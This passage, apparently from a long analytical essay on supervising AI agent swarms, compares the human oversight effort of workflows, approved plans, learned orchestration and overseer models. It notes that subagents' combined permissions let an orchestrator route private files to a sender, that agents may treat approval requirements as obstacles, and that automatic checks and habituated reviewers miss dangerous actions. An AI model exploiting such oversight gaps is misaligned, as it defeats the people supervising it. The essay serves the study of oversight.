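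GPT-5.4 did best, with an average score of 50.5. Kimi K2.5 came ninth with an average of 32.8, despite its training as an orchestrator. It did lead the open models on two of the eight tasks. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number.

Kimi learned with its own tools and with copies of itself as subagents, and *SwarmBench* changed both, so these results don't show that Moonshot's training failed. Zhang argues that a model in effect learns to use the software around it, so changing that software can change how the model behaves. If so, an audit of an orchestrator in one product is weak evidence about the same orchestrator in another. *SwarmBench* also can't separate trained from untrained orchestrators, because most developers don't disclose their training.

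Gao and colleagues also had a model read the records and score how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the answers. Combining consistently scored lowest. Sensible subtasks and good returned messages are therefore not enough to show a supervisor that the final answer is sound. The "bias checker" may correctly reject a trial that the orchestrator then cites anyway, because nothing forces the orchestrator to use the checker's reply.

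The model's scores are a kind of approval given after the work, and they may reward divisions that only look sensible. Gao and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings, but people may be misled in the same way. Rerunning a task with a different division is slower but gives more direct evidence.

### When parts lost their meaning

Older systems show that a module's name may not describe what it does. In a neural module network, small networks with assigned jobs, such as finding objects or counting them, combine to answer a question, and their arrangement looks like an explanation of the answer. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) compared what the modules produced with what their jobs required, on questions about photographs and written passages. The outputs often did not match, so a network could count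 dogs correctly even though the module for finding dogs was doing something else.

The modules strayed from their assigned jobs because they were trained jointly on the final answer, which lets each module do whatever helps the others. When Subramanian and colleagues changed the modules' design and added feedback on each module's own output, the modules did their jobs much better, with little loss of accuracy.

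Hierarchical reinforcement learning had a related problem. An option is a learned routine, such as walking to a door, with a rule for when to hand back control. The option-critic method learns options from reward alone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes how these options can shrink until each lasts for a single action, or how one can grow until it covers the whole task. Either way, the learner is back to ordinary reinforcement learning with no useful division.

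This happens because the reward doesn't require a division. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) notes that single actions are enough for an optimal solution, so options trained for reward tend to disappear. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) prevented this by penalizing the learner for switching options, which made them last longer and end at places such as intersections, where the learner had a choice to make. Moonshot's bonus for parallel work similarly adds the designers' preference for a certain structure to the reward, but Moonshot removes the bonus before training ends.

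*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) suggests that people can also misread why extra parts help. It re-examined option-critic, whose performance improves as developers add options. More options helped because it became less likely that all of them would fail in the same situation. That chance fell from 59% to 4%, while no individual option improved. Specialisation would be the natural explanation for the gain, but the learned rule for ending an option contributed nothing, and in three-fifths of situations a typical option had become fixed on the first action that looked good.

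A swarm could gain in the same way. Subagents called "physiologist", "statistician" and "pharmacist" may improve an iron review just because three attempts are better than one. A supervisor can test this by giving all three the same instructions, with no roles, and combining their answers as before. If the score doesn't change, the improvement came from the extra attempts rather than the roles.

These experiments are only historical background for Kimi, since none used a language model as an orchestrator. Kimi's subagents are also frozen, so they don't undergo the joint training that distorted the modules. The old result is more worrying for newer systems such as WideSeek-R1, which, according to Zhang, trains the lead agent and its subagents together. *Kimi K2.5* reports results on accuracy and speed, and *SwarmBench* rates how clearly an orchestrator assigns responsibilities. Neither measures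 whether training makes a subagent's role stop matching its name, which would require comparing the same orchestrator before and after training.

### Does end-to-end training always win?

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a system whose parts each have a clear purpose. Its developers measure the whole system's performance, then train all the parts together to improve that score. The score rises, but the parts change in ways that make sense only in combination, and soon nobody can understand one of them alone. Developers who refuse to do this fall behind on the metric. Ought expected strong pressure towards this kind of training, pointing to computer vision and language processing, where networks trained end to end had beaten structured systems. But it thought it was still open whether process-based or outcome-based systems would prevail.

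The best system overall must score at least as well as the best system whose parts keep a clear meaning, because systems of that kind are a subset of all possible systems. But we can't infer from this how large the difference is or whether training will find the better system.

The evidence seems to support the weaker claim that training an orchestrator on results helps. Liu and colleagues report that theirs beat the strongest competing method on each of seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, while the executors stayed frozen. In the workflow searches, programs selected by score also mostly beat those that people wrote.

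Full end-to-end training has a weaker record. Moonshot avoided it because it was unstable, and added temporary bonuses because training on success alone could get stuck. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, rewards for completing stages worked better than rewards for outcomes alone. Option-critic is a clearer counterexample, because Liu and Jing found cases in which its learned rule for ending options kept losing reward in proportion to the number of steps, while a fixed rule that always ended them lost far less. So training everything for one metric may lead to a lower score on that metric.

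A higher score does not always require parts without meaning. Subramanian and colleagues recovered much of the modules' intended behaviour with little loss in performance. Liu and colleagues have their orchestrator write its intermediate goals in plain language and instruct it to make them concrete and separately verifiable. However, their reward for "completeness" checks only that a plan has the right format and runs. A plan with no step for checking bias could earn the full completeness reward, and would lose reward only if the final answers were worse.

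Ought's argument therefore works better as a prediction about pressure on developers than as a law about performance. Developers face this pressure when a small gain on a benchmark matters commercially and nobody measures whether the parts still do what their names imply. Ought suggested that a process-based system could resist it by having one component reject any change that blurred another's role, even if the change raised the score. Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this would be fragile, since it depends on a clear line between components that have a role and components that don't.

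### Which guarantees survive

Permitted execution is partly preserved. Software outside the model still controls which tools exist, which agents may use them and how many steps each agent can take, regardless of how the model learned to divide the work. On BrowseComp, for example, Moonshot limited the orchestrator to 15 steps and each subagent to 100. But the software no longer guarantees the order of steps, because the orchestrator chooses it as it goes.

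Limits on each subagent may also not be enough to limit the whole swarm. A hundred subagents with 100 steps each could take 10,000 steps, so the software has to limit the total as well. Permissions also combine. If one subagent can read private files and another can send email, the orchestrator can pass a file's contents from the first to the second, even though neither could leak them alone. Unless the software controls what passes between subagents, it is safest to assume that the swarm can do anything their combined permissions allow. Zhang found that developers of swarms say little in public about how they isolate new subagents from one another.

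Creating a subagent is a tool call, so software can also pause it for approval, which could stop a subagent with an obviously dangerous assignment. But a person who has to approve 100 of them is likely to approve most without much scrutiny, as the testers in Anthropic's study did with single commands. Correcting a run partway through is also difficult. If the user mentions a high iron level after ten subagents have started, the orchestrator has to work out which of them are relying on a false assumption.

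Evaluators can still check whether a step is correct, but only if the subtask has its own standard. Cutting a clip between two times has one, while "analyse the side effects" leaves much more to judgement. In an engineer's workflow, developers can write a test for each step once and reuse it. An orchestrator can invent new subtasks, and each may need a new standard.

Training doesn't guarantee that the orchestrator will be free of multi-step incentives, because it is rewarded for how the whole run turns out. Nothing guarantees sound composition either, so supervisors have to infer from evidence whether the orchestrator tends to divide tasks well. They can find missing steps in the records of past runs, and use planted cases to test whether the orchestrator asks about blood tests when it should. An auditor can test whether a subagent matters by replacing its answer with a wrong one and checking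 whether the final result changes.

Such evidence shows how the model tends to divide work, but nobody has reviewed the division it will produce for the next task. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen runs and finds no serious omissions, the true rate of serious omissions could still be about 1%. That may be acceptable for product comparisons but not for medical advice. The estimate also assumes that future tasks resemble the audited ones and that the orchestrator, its subagents and their tools stay the same.

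## How much oversight effort does each source take?

Every check described so far takes human time, including the audit of 300 runs. Oversight effort is the time people spend writing, reviewing, auditing and maintaining whatever keeps a system supervised. The source of a decomposition affects how much time they spend and when they spend it.

With a workflow, most of the effort comes before the first task. Engineers write the steps, build test cases and later repair the workflow when the inputs or the model change. At Ought, building test cases meant several people answering each question by hand. An approved plan needs a reviewer's attention on every task, as well as some preparation. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* listed things the agent must never delete, and one described constantly maintaining a file of standing instructions. With learned structure,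 people audit a sample of runs and examine the system again whenever its developer releases a new version.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 questions like the one about iron. A workflow takes 40 hours to write and test. Plans take five minutes each to review. For a learned system, auditors spend 30 minutes on each of a random 5% of tasks and 20 hours examining each version. With N tasks and V versions, the effort in minutes per task is

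workflow: 2,400/N

approved plans: 5

learned structure: 0.05 × 30 + 1,200V/N

| Number of tasks | Workflow | Approved plans | Learned structure, one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.0 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| 480 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The workflow and the plans take equal effort at 2,400/5 = 480 tasks. Plans take the least effort up to about 340 tasks, the learned system from there to 800, and the workflow beyond that.

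These thresholds assume that one workflow fits every task. If the 1,000 tasks fall into five kinds and each kind needs its own workflow, writing the workflows takes 200 hours, or 12 minutes a task. Each kind then needs 480 tasks before its workflow takes less effort than approving plans. The learned system might handle all five kinds without extra training, but its 50 audits would cover only ten tasks of each kind. Auditing 50 tasks of each kind would raise its oversight effort from 2.7 minutes a task to 8.7.

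The comparison also depends on how often the models change. With three versions over the 1,000 tasks, the learned system needs 5.1 minutes of oversight per task, slightly more than the five minutes for plans. With a new version every month for a year, it needs 15.9 minutes. Model updates can add to a workflow's effort too, because its steps run on a model. If each of 11 updates requires five hours of retesting, the workflow's effort rises from 2.4 minutes per task to 5.7. Plans still take five minutes, unless newer models write longer ones.

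The same amount of oversight time also gives a different guarantee for each source. For the workflow, 2.4 minutes per task ensures permitted execution on all 1,000 tasks, but nobody looks at any particular one. Reviewing each plan for five minutes gives a judgement on every task's text, but that judgement may have little value. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, editing plans added to people's mental load without making their trust more accurate. For the learned system, 2.7 minutes per task gives an estimate of the fault rate, and even if 50 audits find no faults, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 300 clean audits, which would take 10.2 minutes per task with one version, about twice the effort of reviewing every plan.

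These figures don't include checking the answers. If someone also spends ten minutes reading each answer, the totals over 1,000 tasks average 12.4, 15 and 12.7 minutes per task, and the choice of source makes much less difference to the effort.

### Checking early or at the end

It is unclear how much reviewing a plan shortens the review of the result, because nobody seems to have timed both on the same tasks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) come closest in *When Should Users Check?*, which compares checks during a task with a single check at the end. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, the participants usually went back to the start of the record, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there.

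A simplified version of their calculation shows when an extra check is worthwhile. Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and makes one mistake, which is equally likely at any step. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 5.5 steps on average, which takes 110 seconds. An extra check after step 5 reduces this to three steps, or 60 seconds. A ten-second check therefore saves time overall if more than one task in five contains a mistake. The full method also counts the time people need to find the mistake and selects the checkpoints with the lowest expected total.

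Forty-eight people tried the extra checks with simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.5%. They reduced it by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check was also quicker, because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

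The agent's own execution took up 78% of the time, so much of the time saved was time spent waiting for it. Someone who does other work while an agent runs would gain less. Six of each person's seven trials also contained a mistake, and with a more reliable agent there would be fewer mistakes for checks to catch.

The calculation can't estimate the value of approving a plan because it assumes the starting point is correct. Zhou and colleagues recommend showing users a plan before execution, arguing that early mistakes often come from poorly communicated goals. If they are right, spending a few minutes on the plan could save more time than spending those minutes later, but their experiment didn't test this.

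### How experienced users supervise agents

Approving individual actions can take as long as reviewing a plan. At six seconds each, 50 permission requests take five minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people handle this as they gain experience. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, drawn from Claude Code and from the interface other companies use to access its models. In the table below, a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

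| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation for both increases is that new users approve each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. But Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have changed the setting only because they disliked it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after 20.

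Some interruptions are not oversight. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%).

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude Opus 5 as a model to leave running for hours on large tasks. Approving each step is even less practical in runs that long.

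People also supervised complex work less closely than simple work. On the interface for other companies, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

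Claude can also decide when to involve a person. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These stops save oversight effort if Claude asks at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

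Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks the important thing is that people can intervene when they need to. The evidence on friction is convincing, since many people stop approving each step once they know the product. There is less evidence for relying on intervention instead. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt, so its study can't show that watching works better than approving. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let it run.

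Nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering, where tests often reveal that something has gone wrong. Anthropic expects the shift away from approval to be slower, or to look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A person watching an iron review has no failing test to prompt them to interrupt.

### The load on reviewers

Agents that are interrupted less produce more finished work for someone to review. Anthropic reports that among business customers of Claude Code, users of the automatic check submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). These users chose the setting themselves, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

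*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how reviewers' workload changed at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

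| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People kept up by looking less closely at most changes and leaving others to automated review. The AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. That time includes waiting, so reviewers may not have spent 20% more time reading.

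The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, He and colleagues warn that many defects do not lead to reversals, and that code which is hard to maintain may take longer to cause problems. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on AI spending, so other firms may see less growth in output.

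The review load can be heavier at companies where one person reviews most of an agent's work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who saw a week's changes grow from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading 10,000 lines would take 20 hours.

Reviewers respond to such pressure in ways that make their effort hard to measure. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Line comments fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Yet the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because changes waited longer in a queue.

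This could be fatigue, or reviewers could have learned that the agents deserved more trust. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, because the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey in which 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The five minutes per plan in the worked example may therefore shrink to two by the 500th plan, which would look like greater efficiency.

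### Ways to cut the review

A reviewer can approve a whole class of plans at once. If the 1,000 tasks fall into 20 classes and each class takes 30 minutes to approve, the effort drops from five minutes per task to 0.6 minutes. But the reviewer can no longer notice a case that doesn't fit its class, such as a person with too much iron in a class meant for people with too little. A mistake in an approved plan also affects 50 tasks on average instead of one.

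People can approve a much broader class of actions than they intend. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In another 31, the effects were not clear from the approval request. For example, approving a command to run a setup script authorises everything in the script.

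Reviewing only what has changed works well for workflows and written plans, because software can show which lines differ. This kind of review can still miss a problem in how a new line interacts with an old one, or an old step that has become wrong because the tools around it changed. It doesn't work for a model's weights. A developer can list every number that differs between two versions, but an auditor couldn't learn from that list how the model now divides its work, and so has to test the model again.

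Another option is to review only high-stakes steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk actions and checking them later, and requiring a preview or approval for high-impact ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar scheme in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asked the user before taking actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some tasks. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so a person who approved just those would see eight requests per 1,000 actions.

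But *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that fewer approval requests help only if the remaining ones cover the steps that matter. In an iron review, searching, reading and summarising are all reversible, so the agent could draw on studies of the wrong patients and give harmful advice without triggering a request. Requiring approval based on a step's immediate effects protects files and bank accounts much better than it protects the quality of an answer.

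Developers can also make approval unnecessary by restricting what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls such isolation safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Like a workflow, isolation then takes more work in advance and less on each task.

Tests can replace some reading, though often less than people hope. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that agents now usually write the tests along with the code, so a person has to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. Tests save effort when someone writes a requirement once and reuses it, as in a workflow, but they may save none on a one-off task.

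Delegating review to an overseer model removes the most human effort. In OpenAI's Codex, a separate agent can approve or refuse the main agent's requests to act outside the restricted environment. OpenAI says sessions with this setting stop for a person about 200 times less often. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests, and after a refusal the main agent must find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent working to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

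Delegation gives up the independent knowledge a person might bring, and some errors still get through, such as the 11% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic check missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that models reviewing code spent about three-quarters of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running the code. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

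People also have to supervise the overseer. Suppose they check 5% of the plans it approves, at five minutes each, and spend 20 hours testing each version of the overseer. For one version and 1,000 tasks, this averages 1.45 minutes a task, compared with five minutes for reviewing every plan. But people now spend their effort on samples and new versions, as they do for learned structure, and nobody has read the other 95% of approved plans.
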